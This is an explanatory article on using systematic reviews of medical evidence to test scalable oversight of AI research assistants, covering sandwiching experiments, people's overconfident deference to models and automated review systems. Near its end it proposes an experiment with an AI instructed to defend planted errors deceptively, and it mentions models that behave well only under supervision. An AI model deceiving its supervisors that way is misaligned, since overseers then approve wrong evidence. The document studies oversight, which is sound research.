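# Systematic reviewing as a testbed for overseeing AI research assistants

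## Systematic reviews and the problem of overseeing AI research

A systematic review is a study that collects, appraises and combines all the research on a set question, following a protocol written beforehand. Doctors and guideline panels use systematic reviews to choose between treatments, and regulators draw on them when they license drugs, because they could not read all the underlying studies themselves. The method developed in medicine, but researchers now also use it in education, social policy and environmental science. AI systems can carry out most steps of a review, and can do so faster than anyone can check the result against its sources. Reviewing is therefore a good setting for studying how people can supervise AI that does scientific work.

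Much of the method comes from Cochrane, a not-for-profit network of researchers, clinicians and patients founded in 1993. It is named after Archie Cochrane, a British physician who had faulted his profession for keeping no critical, regularly updated summary of its randomised trials (studies that assign people to treatments by chance). Cochrane publishes systematic reviews on health questions, called Cochrane reviews, under its own rules for methods. Each rule is either mandatory or highly desirable, and editors can reject a review that skips a mandatory one without a good reason. *Introduction* (Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues, 2024), the opening chapter of Cochrane's Handbook, credits these reviews with changing how doctors treat women at risk of giving birth too early and with raising doubts about widely used influenza drugs.

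### One review from start to finish

Suppose a team of reviewers wants to know whether weighted blankets help people who sleep badly. (The review is invented, and so are its numbers.)

The team first turns this into a question precise enough to sort studies with, usually by following the PICO scheme (population, intervention, comparison, outcome). Here the population is adults with diagnosed insomnia, the intervention is a weighted blanket used for at least four weeks, the comparison is an ordinary blanket, and the outcome is the score on an insomnia questionnaire, where a lower score means better sleep.

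The team then writes and publishes a protocol that states which studies will count, where it will search, which result it will take from each trial and how it will combine them. Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins (2024) explain in *Starting a review* that the protocol comes first so that reviewers' judgements depend as little as possible on what the studies found. A trial may report sleep at four, eight and twelve weeks on two questionnaires, and a team that chose among these after reading the results could unintentionally pick the most flattering one. The protection is partial because people who know a field already know some of its results, which is one reason Lasserson and colleagues want methodologists on the team as well as topic specialists.

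The team lists every term an author might have used for insomnia and for weighted blankets, then runs the query in several databases of medical literature. *Search strategy development* (Arber, Wood and Miller, 2024) describes the aim as finding as many of the relevant studies as possible, which in practice means accepting many irrelevant ones. Cochrane tells its reviewers not to restrict the search by language or publication status, because whether and where a trial is published can depend on its results. The blanket search returns 10,000 records.

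Screening means deciding which of those records are eligible. The reviewers read titles and abstracts, discard what is plainly irrelevant, and then read the full text of the rest. Fifty records remain. Some of them describe the same trial, since trial teams often publish several papers from one study. The reviewers have to link these by registration number, sponsor or number of participants to avoid counting anyone twice.

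The reviewers then copy the facts and numbers they need from each trial into a structured form, a step called data extraction. This involves more than copying. Li, Higgins and Deeks (2024) point out in *Collecting data* that papers often omit the standard deviation (the spread of the scores), so reviewers have to work it out from a confidence interval or a P value, and that two reports of one trial can give conflicting figures.

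The team also rates each trial's risk of bias, meaning how far its design or conduct could have pushed the result away from the truth. *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues) sets out RoB 2, the tool that Cochrane recommends. Reviewers apply it to one result at a time, answering fixed questions about the randomisation, departures from the intended treatment, missing outcome data, the measurement of the outcome and the selection of the reported result. An algorithm turns the answers into a proposed judgement of low risk, some concerns or high risk (Cochrane, *RoB 2*). Blanket trials would do poorly on measurement because the participants, who can feel whether their blanket is heavy, also fill in the questionnaire.

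Meta-analysis is the statistical combination of results from several studies into one estimate. Suppose that only three of the trials report the questionnaire score at the time point named in the protocol. For each of them the reviewers compute an effect, here the difference between the two groups' mean scores, and then take a weighted average. A very common way to set the weights is the inverse-variance method, which Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, write as follows:

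pooled estimate = Σ (Yᵢ × 1/SEᵢ²) ÷ Σ (1/SEᵢ²)

Yᵢ is the estimated effect in trial i, and SEᵢ is its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary by chance if researchers repeated the trial. Each trial's weight is 1 divided by the square of its standard error, so halving the standard error quadruples the weight. Large trials usually have smaller standard errors and so count for more. Deeks and colleagues note that these weights minimize the uncertainty of the pooled estimate.

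| Trial | Difference in score | Standard error | Weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4.0 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 5% |
| B | −1.0 | 0.5 | 4.00 | 76% |
| C | −2.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 19% |

The pooled estimate is −7.0 ÷ 5.25, or −1.33 points (95% confidence interval −2.19 to −0.48), which is a small benefit. A simple average of the three trials would have been −2.33, because it would have given the small, imprecise trial A the same weight as trial B.

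The weights also determine how much a mistake changes the pooled estimate. If the reviewer had copied trial B's result with the wrong sign, as +1.0, the pooled estimate would be +0.19 and would no longer show a benefit. The same error in trial A would move the estimate only to −0.95. In both cases the confidence interval would be as wide as before. An attentive reader might notice that the trials now disagree, but would have to open the paper on trial B to learn why. Li and colleagues list a reversed direction of effect among the errors that reviewers should look for.

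In this plain form, the method treats the trials as estimates of one underlying effect. Reviewers who think the true effect differs from trial to trial can use a random-effects meta-analysis instead. They estimate the variance of the true effects and add it to each SEᵢ² before inverting the sum, which makes the weights more even.

The team ends by grading how certain the evidence is. *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) describes the GRADE scheme, which rates certainty as high, moderate, low or very low. Reviewers choose a level by considering the risk of bias, inconsistency between the studies, indirectness (the studies covered somewhat different people or treatments from those in the question), imprecision and publication bias. The blanket team might lower its rating by one level because the outcome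 was self-reported and by another because the evidence comes from only three trials. It would then conclude, with low certainty, that weighted blankets may help a little.

### Why two people do the same work

Cochrane will not publish a review by one person. At least two people must judge independently whether each study is eligible, and at least two must extract the outcome data. For the first pass through titles and abstracts, Cochrane's *Selecting studies to include in the review* calls a second independent screener desirable but not mandatory.

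The rule exists partly to limit the influence of one person's biases and partly because later readers are unlikely to catch mistakes. Peer reviewers, editors and readers rarely detect errors made during extraction, according to Li and colleagues, and published reviews do contain such errors. Two people copying the same table seldom make the same mistake, so comparing their forms shows the team where to look. Most disagreements come from a simple error by one of the two, and a short conversation settles them. For the few that remain, the team asks a further person to judge which answer is right, a step called adjudication, or writes to the people who ran the trial.

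It matters that the second person works without seeing the first person's answers. Li and colleagues cite a 2006 comparison by Buscemi and others, in which two independent extractors made fewer errors than one extractor whose form a second person then verified. A likely explanation is that a checker who sees a plausible number already filled in tends to accept it. This is relevant to AI because people most often propose having a machine fill in the form and a person verify it. Independent extraction can still miss errors, because if both extractors misread an ambiguous table in the same way, their forms agree and nobody looks again.

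### Recall, precision and F1

A human or machine screener can miss eligible records or select ineligible ones. Recall, which medical papers call sensitivity, is the share of eligible records that the screener selects. Precision is the share of selected records that are eligible.

Take the 10,000 blanket records, of which 50 are eligible, and a system that selects 60 records, 45 of them eligible. Its recall is 45 ÷ 50, or 0.90. Its precision is 45 ÷ 60, or 0.75. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

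F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.90 ÷ 1.65 ≈ 0.82

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a system cannot score highly by doing well on one and badly on the other. Accuracy would be useless here. The system classified 9,980 of the 10,000 records correctly, or 99.8 per cent, but rejecting every record would give an accuracy of 99.5 per cent.

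F1 also has a weakness here, because it treats wrongly selecting a record and missing an eligible one as equally bad, while reviewers consider a missed record worse. Somebody can read and discard the 15 records that the system wrongly selected in a few hours, but the five it missed are left out of the review and may never be found. A system that selected 150 records, including all 50 eligible ones, would have an F1 of only 0.50, yet most review teams would prefer it.

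Recall also takes more work to measure than precision. Anyone can measure this system's precision by reading the 60 records it selected, but measuring its recall requires knowing how many relevant records are among the 9,940 it rejected. There are only five, or about one in 2,000.

### What a human review costs

Borah, Brown and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of the time and workers needed to conduct systematic reviews*, studied 195 published reviews from PROSPERO, an international register where reviewers record their plans. The mean time from registered start to publication was 67.3 weeks, with a range of 6 to 186. The average review had five people working on it. The searches returned between 27 and 92,020 records, and the median share included was just under 1 per cent, so the blanket review's 50 in 10,000 is not unusual.

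The 67-week figure is probably an underestimate. When Borah and colleagues searched PROSPERO in July 2014, it held 3,684 registered reviews, and only 195 were both marked as complete and linked to a publication. Slow reviews still in progress could not enter the sample. Borah and colleagues also acknowledge that the registered start may come after weeks of preparation. Cumpston and colleagues report that full reviews under Cochrane's methods often take more than two years after the team publishes its protocol.

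Calendar time includes waiting for journals and for colleagues with other jobs, so it is a poor measure of labour. Borah and colleagues cite an older study of labour by Allen and Olkin, who used the time logs of specialists at a private company for 37 reviews. The median review took 1,110 hours, and the range was 216 to 2,518. Borah and colleagues call the median a little over a person-year, which looks too high because 1,110 hours is about 28 weeks of work for one person at forty hours a week. Screening seems to be the longest stage. A library guide from Rutgers University allows two to six months for it, compared with one to three for data extraction.

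### The oversight problem

Suppose an AI system does the review instead of the team. It runs the search, screens the 10,000 records, extracts the numbers and returns a pooled estimate with several pages of fluent explanation. Nobody has read the fifty papers or the records that the system rejected. A guideline panel still has to decide whether to recommend the blankets. If the panel asks people to redo the whole review, it waits a year or more and gains nothing from the AI. If it trusts the synthesis without checking it, a reversed sign in trial B distorts the evidence behind its recommendation.

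Human reviewers already accept some unchecked work. *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation* (Schmidt, Finnerty Mutlu and colleagues, 2025) is a running review of software for data extraction. For the latest update, the team screened the database records only until their software estimated that they had found 95 per cent of the eligible ones. One person then extracted the data, and a second checked a random tenth of the publications. These shortcuts are reasonable for a team whose members know the field and have read the papers. They are harder to defend when the extractor is an AI system whose mistakes nobody has yet characterised. Schmidt and colleagues found that publications on tools built on large language models tend to report measures such as recall less well than earlier work did, and are harder to reproduce.

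In AI safety, scalable oversight means methods that let people supervise AI whose work they could not fully check unaided. Such a method might have a second AI system criticise the first, split a large judgement into pieces small enough for a person to verify, or direct a few hours of human checking to the places where an error would change the conclusion. Researchers hope these methods will keep working as AI systems become more capable than the people supervising them.

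To test whether such a method works, researchers need tasks on which somebody can eventually establish the right answer. In one design, called sandwiching, non-experts supervise a model on a task, and experts who can do the task score the result. Systematic reviewing supplies many suitable tasks because a published review lists the studies its team included and the numbers the team took from them. A tester can give an AI system only the review's question and compare its output with the published review. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Clinical Evidence Synthesis with Large Language Models*, did this for TrialMind, a pipeline of language-model steps that searches for studies, screens them and extracts their data. They built a reference standard, the set of answers treated as correct in scoring, from 100 published reviews of cancer treatments covering 2,220 studies.

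TrialMind, using 2024 models, extracted study characteristics with an accuracy between 0.72 and 0.83, depending on the type of treatment, so roughly one item in five was wrong or missing by that standard. Wang and colleagues linked each extracted item to its place in the source so that a person could check it, and let users correct the output of one stage before the next began. A systematic review suits this kind of supervision because it produces intermediate results that a person can read, such as a list of eligible studies, a table of numbers, and a set of risk-of-bias ratings.

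Published reviews are an imperfect standard for scoring an AI's work because they contain mistakes. When the AI and the review disagree, the AI is sometimes right, but its answer is still scored as an error. Scores may also be inflated by contamination, which occurs when a model has been trained on the published review, or finds it during the search, and repeats its answers without doing the work.

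## The sandwiching experiment and its fit to systematic reviews

Cotra (2021) proposed sandwiching in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* as a way to practise supervising AI that has more knowledge than its supervisors. Cotra thought that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, probably had enough medical knowledge to give better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but tended to imitate a random internet user instead. Laypeople could try to get the better advice out of it, and doctors who had not taken part could then judge how well they had done. The design is called sandwiching because the model's ability would lie between those of the two groups.

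### Three parties and two loops

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022, most of them at the AI company Anthropic) presents the proposal as an experimental protocol with three parties. The non-experts understand the task and want it done properly, but lack some skill or knowledge they need to do it or to check the model's work. The model has most of that skill or knowledge, but performs well below its ability when simply asked for an answer. The experts can do the task, but their only role is to grade the results.

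The experiment runs in two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model by prompting it, cross-examining it or training it. They may not use any help from the experts, including anything the experts have already written. The loop ends when the non-experts are convinced the model is doing the task well. The experts then compare the result with what the same model does under their own careful supervision. In the outer loop, the researchers change the supervision method and run the inner loop again, until they can say whether any method of that kind is good enough and, if none is, how often and how badly such methods fail.

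Bowman and colleagues want methods that let non-experts finish the inner loop correctly on the first attempt and with good reason for their confidence, because no expert will correct them in real use. A method that reaches a good result after five rounds of expert marking has not met that standard, since the marks may have steered it. Cotra, replying to a comment on the original post, endorsed the strict form of the rule, in which no data from the experts enters the training process.

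A commenter on the post doubted that the problem has a general solution, comparing it to the difficulty between a business owner who knows no law and a lawyer who doesn't know what the owner wants. People have faced that difficulty for centuries, and an owner who also knows the law still tends to get a better contract. The analogy is a fair warning, but people can check an AI system in some ways that a lawyer would not tolerate, such as asking it the same question twenty times with no memory of its earlier answers.

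### The first experiment

Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version. Participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. One task used MMLU, multiple-choice questions taken largely from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. The other used QuALITY, questions about short stories of around 5,000 words. Reading such a story takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had only five minutes per question, so the time limit made them non-experts at a task they could otherwise have done.

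Five paid participants worked on each task, and each answered 100 questions with the help of a 52-billion-parameter chat model and a different 100 without it. Bowman and colleagues then dropped one person from each group, because these two had done far better unaided than the other participants (84 per cent correct against 57 on MMLU, and 89 against 49 on QuALITY) and had also beaten the model.

| Accuracy, per cent | MMLU | QuALITY |
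|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Person with model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with model, combined vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People working with the model beat the best automatic method by about ten points on both tasks. Some of the gain came from strategies they described in their notes. On QuALITY, they asked the model for a quotation that contained the answer, then looked for it in the story. On MMLU, they asked the model separately whether each option was true or false, clearing the conversation between questions, and checked for contradictions. Some asked for facts and definitions before asking for an answer, so that a wrong answer would not influence their thinking.

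The results on confidence are less encouraging. With the model's help, participants' average confidence on MMLU rose from 54 to 80 per cent, while their accuracy rose from 57 to 75. On 84 of the 100 questions the combined vote reached 99 per cent confidence, the highest the scoring allowed, but it was right on only 81 per cent of them. That gap matters to anyone who has to decide when to approve an AI's work.

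The results cover only eight participants. Bowman and colleagues removed two others, who were the most able to do without the model, and they acknowledge the selection effect. They also showed participants the correct answer after every question. Participants seem to have learned little from this (accuracy rose by an average of 0.7 per cent between the first and second halves), but it spared them the harder job of judging for themselves whether their method was reliable. The expert figure for MMLU is the test makers' guess at how a committee of specialists would do.

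### When people defer to the model

A person working with a model can outperform both the person alone and the model alone without checking the model's answers. If the person answers the questions they are sure of and copies the model on the rest, the pair combines what each knows. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) obtained Bowman's data and found signs of this. On MMLU, assisted participants were less likely to be right when their conversation with the model went beyond one turn. This isn't conclusive, because harder questions may have led to longer conversations. But if copying explains part of the gain from working together, the gain should shrink as models improve, because there will be fewer facts that the person knows and the model does not.

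Recchia and colleagues then ran two studies of their own with questions that participants were unlikely to know the answers to. The topics were contract law, the law of evidence, medicine or surgery, and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Every question had two possible answers.

The first study recruited 192 participants online, and each answered four questions. They gave a first answer with a probability, talked to GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model, when asked directly beforehand, got exactly three of the four right. Participants' accuracy rose from 55 to 71 per cent, still below the 75 per cent they would have scored by copying the model's direct answers.

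The published figures allow a rough reconstruction of why. Each participant met one question on which the model's direct answer was wrong, which makes 192 such cases, and participants got 72 of them right, or 38 per cent. The overall score then implies that they got about 18 per cent of the other questions wrong, although the model had those right. Let *a* be the model's accuracy, *c* the share of its wrong answers that people correct, and *s* the share of its right answers that people spoil. People improve on the model only if

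c × (1 − a) > s × a

If the model is right 75 per cent of the time, *c* has to be more than three times *s*, so these participants would have needed to correct 54 per cent of the wrong answers. If it is right 95 per cent of the time, *c* has to be nineteen times *s*, and a supervisor who overrules 2 per cent of the correct answers must correct 38 per cent of the wrong ones to break even. Supervision therefore gets harder to justify as the model improves, unless the supervisor overrules almost no correct answers.

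Recchia and colleagues also read the 72 conversations in which people had beaten the model. In 20 of them, the model had given the right answer during the chat. In 40, about a fifth of the 192 cases, participants had caught the model in a contradiction, pieced the answer together from several probes, or both. People would find fewer contradictions in a model that had consistent mistaken beliefs or was trying to deceive them.

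Half the participants also read two arguments written by a language model, one for each answer, before chatting. The arguments made no overall difference to accuracy, but in an exploratory analysis, participants who read them did better on the questions where the model was wrong.

The second study tested supervision under more favourable conditions. Over several weeks, 106 British freelancers who had already done a short version of the task adequately each answered 48 questions, for $17.50 a question. For each question, they saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also received a list of points to look up, written by the same model. Accuracy was 73 per cent with the list, 74 per cent without it, and 75 per cent for the model alone. After their research, participants in both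 groups were more confident in the model's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attributed this to confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. Someone who confirms one claim in an explanation may take this as support for the conclusion.

A separate group of ten people who never saw the model's answers also averaged 73 per cent, and two of them scored higher than all 106 participants in the main study. This is consistent with the AI's answers having held back participants in the main study, but ten people are too few to show that.

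These studies used models from 2023 and two-option questions. Lack of motivation is a weaker explanation for the results, because the researchers offered 39 of the 106 participants in the second study $15 for each correct answer, and they too became more confident in wrong answers. The two studies also set a baseline that Bowman's experiment lacked, since a supervision method has to beat simply believing a model that is usually right. Recchia and colleagues know of no published test in which a method with human judges has beaten this baseline with a modern frontier model. They also cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and others, which found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone.

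### A sandwich with simulated people

Newer work has moved from exam questions to longer tasks. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) studies the task of writing the requirements document for a website. The user has a site in mind but cannot specify it the way a professional would. An AI agent breaks the job into a tree of small decisions. At each one, the user can choose between options, rank them, or answer "don't know" or "don't care". The agent revises the rest of the tree after each answer. The score is the share of the requirements in a hidden target document that the finished document satisfies.

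With GPT-5 writing the document, the method scored 0.67, against 0.50 for ordinary conversation and 0.48 for OpenAI's coding tool working without any questions. The headline gain of 54 per cent, achieved with Gemini 2.5 Pro, is relative to ordinary conversation, which scored lower with that model than no conversation. Relative to no conversation, the gain is about 19 per cent.

In the main results, one language model plays the non-expert and another does the marking. The simulated user has the target document in its instructions, so it can give answers that a real client might not be able to put into words. Zhou and colleagues checked the simulation against some real users, but the experiment mainly shows that structured questions get more information out of a user who has it. Such questions would be useful at the start of a review, when somebody has to turn a vague question into eligibility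 criteria.

### Reviewing as a sandwich

None of these experiments used a systematic review, but the three parties are easy to identify in one. The model is the AI system that screens studies, extracts data and pools results. The experts are trained reviewers who work from the same papers and settle their disagreements by adjudication. An experiment that uses a published review's answers in place of the experts makes the same simplification as Bowman's.

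The non-expert could be a member of a guideline panel, a civil servant or a recent science graduate, someone who can read a results table but lacks the experience to notice an implausible number in it. Suppose the trials of weighted blankets report a standard deviation of about 6 points on the insomnia questionnaire, and the AI has entered 0.9 for one trial with 40 people per group. An experienced reviewer would suspect that 0.9 is a standard error, since 6 divided by the square root of 40 is about 0.95, while a novice would see only that the number matches the paper. The mistake makes the trial's standard error about six times too small and its weight in the meta-analysis about forty times too large.

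An experiment can also create non-experts by limiting participants' time, as Bowman did with QuALITY. For systematic reviewing, this may be more realistic than using novices, because even a specialist cannot repeat a thousand hours of work in an afternoon. A hurried specialist is likely to miss errors in papers they had no time to open, while a novice may read an error and approve it.

In the inner loop, the non-expert gives the AI the protocol, looks at a sample of its decisions, and opens some of the papers. They then change the instructions and run the AI again, stopping when they are willing to sign off on the result. After that, the researchers reveal the experts' answers.

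Sandwiching stops working if the AI becomes better than the experts, because they would then mark some of its correct answers wrong. Cotra expected methods that work in sandwiching experiments to have a good chance of still working when the AI is slightly better than the experts, provided they had worked across several subjects and with people of different ability. Recchia's reanalysis gives some reason to doubt this, since a method may work only because the people still know things the model does not.

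Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, suggest what to do when no single expert can mark the whole task. Their method uses specialists who can only rule answers out. For a question with K options, the researchers pick one option at random and ask the specialist in charge of it whether it is the answer. Usually the reply is no. If *q* is the share of those questions on which the model avoided the option that the specialist had rejected, an unbiased estimate of the model's accuracy is

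accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

If there are four options and the model avoids the rejected one 90 per cent of the time, its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70 per cent. At that accuracy, the researchers need about 3.9 times as many rejections as full answers for the same precision. The formula does not apply to extracted numbers, because they do not come from a short list of options, but the division of labour does, since a statistician who knows nothing about insomnia can still spot an impossible standard deviation.

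### Where reviews make a good testbed and where they do not

The strongest practical argument for using reviews is that many expert answers already exist. Recruiting doctors or lawyers to mark AI output is expensive, whereas a researcher can score an AI's screening or extraction against thousands of completed reviews. But published reviews contain errors, each is correct only up to the date of its last search, and having seen the reviews in training can inflate an AI's score. Bowman and colleagues had a related worry about their exam questions, which resemble material common on the web, because supervision will matter most on tasks unlike those a model has trained on.

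A written protocol helps because it fixes what counts as a right answer before anybody sees the AI's work, and because the non-expert and the AI can follow the same instructions as the experts. Protocols still leave gaps. If the blanket protocol requires four weeks of use and a third of the participants in a four-week trial stopped after two weeks, careful reviewers could disagree about including the trial. A score that treats one of their answers as correct would then partly measure luck. The protocol also removes much of what makes research hard to supervise. Cotra wanted to practise on what the post calls fuzzy tasks, for which nobody can write down a simple rule that separates good work from bad. Much of a review is less fuzzy than that, and a supervision method that works by comparing output with a protocol can't be used on research that has no protocol.

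Each step of a review also produces a readable result, so a researcher can test supervision of screening separately from extraction and see where a method failed. But high scores on the individual steps do not guarantee a sound conclusion. In the blanket example, the pooled estimate from three trials was −1.33. If screening had missed trial B, the other two would have given −2.4, nearly twice the benefit, and checking the extraction from those two trials would not have revealed the omission.

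Review teams record their decisions, so a marker can compare the AI with the experts item by item. But a review normally lists its included studies and gives only a count of the records the team rejected based on title and abstract. When an AI selects a study that is not in the review, the marker often cannot tell whether the team rejected it or never found it.

Finally, the sources are open to inspection. A non-expert who doubts a number can look it up in the paper, which they can't do with a model's recollection of medical knowledge. Bowman's participants did well with quotations for this reason. But a quotation proves only that the number is in the paper, not that it belongs to the right time point, group or questionnaire, and in Recchia's second study access to the whole internet left people more confident in wrong answers. Open sources may also make the task too easy. With enough time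 a non-expert could extract everything unaided, and we would then learn little from the experiment about supervising work that people cannot do. Some sources are not open, because they are behind a paywall or were emailed to the review team by the people who ran the trial.

Sandwiching experiments with today's ordinary models are also limited because these models mostly make honest mistakes. Cotra acknowledged that she was very uncertain how much such practice would help against a model that behaves well under supervision and badly afterwards.

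### A possible experiment

An experiment could start with data extraction, the easiest step to begin with. The researchers would collect sixty meta-analyses, each with five trials and questionnaire scores as the outcome, from reviews that their teams have finished but not yet published, so that no model can have seen the answers. Two trained reviewers would extract the data from each trial independently, a third would settle any disagreements, and the researchers would seal the results.

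An AI system without internet access extracts the same data and computes the pooled estimates. A conclusion counts as right if it lies within a tenth of a standard deviation of the experts' estimate. The researchers arrange for the AI to be wrong in 15 of the 60 meta-analyses. If it makes too few mistakes of its own, they plant typical ones, such as a reversed sign, a standard error entered as a standard deviation, or a result from week eight instead of week twelve. They report planted and natural errors separately.

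The participants are 180 science graduates with no training in review methods. Bowman had to remove unusually able people after seeing their results, so the researchers here use a pre-test to screen them out before assigning anyone to an arm. Each participant works on eight randomly chosen meta-analyses and has 45 minutes for each, which is not enough time to read five papers properly. Participants may practise on other meta-analyses and see the answers to those, but they get no feedback on the eight.

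| Arm | Who takes part | What they have | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 60 graduates | Protocol and papers | Shows whether the task is beyond them |
| Deference | Nobody | The AI's result, accepted unread | Baseline of 75 per cent |
| Free checking | 60 graduates | Papers, the AI's table and a chat with the AI | Ordinary supervision |
| Structured checking | 60 graduates | The same, in a fixed order and with a second AI's criticisms | The method under test |
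| Expert supervision | Trained reviewers, no time limit | Papers and the AI's table | Upper limit |

People in the structured arm extract the data from the largest trial themselves before they see the AI's table. Bowman and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bansal and others in which human–AI teams did worse when the AI gave its answer first, and Cochrane's preference for independent extraction also supports this order. The participants then receive a list of suspected errors from a second AI system, ranked by how much each would change the pooled estimate.

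The main outcome is the share of meta-analyses for which the participant signs off on a correct conclusion. Each of the three graduate arms produces 480 judgements. Telling 75 per cent from 85 per cent would take about 250 per arm if the judgements were independent, but more are needed because one person's judgements resemble each other. The graduates would work 1,080 hours in total, which comes to $21,600 at $20 an hour, Surge's minimum rate and the rate in Bowman's experiment. Extracting data from 300 trials twice would probably cost more.

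The method will have worked if the structured arm scores clearly above both 75 per cent and the free-checking arm. A group that corrected 9 of the 15 wrong conclusions and wrongly changed 2 of the 45 right ones would reach 87 per cent, while one that behaved like the participants in Recchia's first study would end near 71. The unaided arm must also score well below 75, or the task was too easy for the graduates to need the AI. Participants also state how sure they are at each sign-off, and about 95 per cent of the conclusions they call at least 95 per cent certain should be right. If the average score rises but participants are still certain about many wrong tables, the method has failed at what a guideline panel would need it for.

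The last comparison, with the expert arm, shows how much of the achievable gain the method delivers. A second round could test the method against a deceptive AI. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) proposes scoring a supervision method by how far it favours a truthful AI over a deceptive one. The researchers could instruct the AI to defend its planted errors in the chat in half of the cases, and to admit them when a participant asks in the other half. With a good method, participants would approve the defended errors no more often than the admitted ones.

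## Systems that carry out a whole review, 2024 to 2026

The supervision experiment sketched above requires an AI system that can do the reviewers' work. Since 2024, developers have built several that run from the search to a table of extracted data, and a few that also draft the paper. They all follow roughly the order of a human review, but they differ in how much human input they involve and how well anyone has tested them.

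### From research pipeline to commercial product

TrialMind is the 2024 pipeline that extracted study characteristics with an accuracy of 0.72 to 0.83. It starts from the PICO elements of the question. A language model proposes terms for the treatment and the condition, expands them, and joins them into a query for PubMed, the main public index of medical papers. The model then drafts eligibility criteria, which the user can edit, and judges whether each record meets each criterion, fails it or is unclear on it. TrialMind ranks the records by the sum of these judgements, and the user selects from the list.

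Wang and colleagues measured what share of the studies in their set of 100 published reviews each search method found. TrialMind found 78 per cent on average, GPT-4 found 7 per cent when simply asked for a query, and what they call the human baseline found 19 per cent. For that baseline, somebody picked key terms out of the PICO elements and added synonyms from a medical thesaurus. A trained searcher would do much more, so the 19 per cent is a poor guide to how well human searchers perform. For the immunotherapy reviews, TrialMind's queries returned 22,084 studies and the baseline returned 958, so a good part of the difference in recall may come from TrialMind returning more studies.

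Extraction accuracy varied widely between kinds of data. In the immunotherapy reviews, TrialMind got 95 per cent of the items on study design right, 74 per cent of those on participants, and only 42 per cent of the results, which are what a meta-analysis needs. Wang and colleagues therefore built a separate step for results. The user names the outcome and the patient group, the model finds the passage and writes a short program to convert the numbers to a standard form, and a person enters them into statistical software. Accuracy in this step ranged from 65 to 84 per cent. Of the 76 errors they analysed, 36 were inaccurate values and only three were invented ones. The model can take a figure for the wrong group, for example, when a paper gives the total number of people treated but later reports outcomes only for those with lung cancer.

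In a timed test with only two participants, data extraction was more accurate and took 63 per cent less time with TrialMind than without it.

Elicit, a company that sells research software, released its systematic review product in February 2025 and a much larger version in May 2026. The newer version combines keyword queries, which anyone can rerun, with a semantic search that matches papers by meaning, and can gather up to 40,000 papers. Elicit's model screens titles, abstracts and full texts, and gives a reason and a supporting quotation for each decision. It can assist two human reviewers or replace the second. Each extracted value links to the passage, table or figure it came from. Elicit then drafts a report and exports the flow diagram recommended in PRISMA 2020, the standard 27-item guideline for reporting systematic reviews.

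Elicit's first test, in 2025, used 58 published reviews. The company took the question from each review, let the product write its own screening criteria, and found that the product kept 93.6 per cent of the papers the reviewers had included. Its specificity, the share of ineligible records it rejected, was 62.8 per cent. The ineligible papers came from another search engine, and Elicit had a language model remove any that looked too relevant. This guards against counting an eligible paper as ineligible, but it also removes the hardest cases. For extraction, a language model compared the product's answers with 128 vetted ones and put the product's accuracy at 94 per cent. That model agreed with human checkers only 89 per cent of the time, so it can measure an error rate of 6 per cent only roughly.

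The 2026 figures are higher. On Elicit's blog, Prasad gives 95 per cent recall for the search, 97 per cent for abstract screening, 99 per cent for full-text screening and 96 per cent for extraction, across 994 Cochrane reviews. In announcing the new version, Elicit says the extraction figure covers methods, participants and interventions. It does not list trial results, on which TrialMind did worst. Contamination is also possible, because Cochrane reviews are widely available online.

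### Teams of agents

Two systems from the autumn of 2026 divide the work among agents, which are language models that each have their own instructions and tools.

The first system is ReviewPilot (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). A lead agent talks to the researcher and starts a stage only when the earlier stages it depends on are complete and up to date. One agent proposes the search. Another reads the eligibility criteria and a sample of the records, then writes guidance on borderline cases. The researcher must confirm the criteria and this guidance before screening starts, and must confirm the list of data to extract and the coding rules before extraction starts. The screening agent places each record on a five-step scale from "definitely exclude" to "definitely include", with a one-sentence reason and a quotation. The extraction agent returns each value with a quotation. The software searches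 the PDF for the quoted words and marks the value as verified if it finds them, although the quotation may not support the value. A researcher who overrules a screening decision must give a reason, and the original decision stays on file.

Xue and colleagues tested the screening on 5,614 records about Lassa, Nipah, SARS and Zika from the dataset released with AgentSLR, an earlier system for epidemiological reviews. Epidemiologists working with Imperial College London had judged 854 of the records eligible. The main score is macro F1, the average of the F1 for eligible records and the F1 for ineligible ones. ReviewPilot scored between 0.757 and 0.776 depending on the language model, while a single plain prompt to the same models scored between 0.567 and 0.696.

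Xue and colleagues acknowledge that this score does not show how many eligible records a system missed. The number follows from two other figures they publish, the macro recall *R* (the average of recall on the eligible and on the ineligible records) and the share *s* of all records that the system kept:

eligible records found = (2R − 1 + 5,614 × s ÷ 4,760) ÷ (1 ÷ 854 + 1 ÷ 4,760)

Here 4,760 is the number of ineligible records. For ReviewPilot running on OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, *R* is 0.861 and *s* is 0.274, which gives 757 records found and 97 missed.

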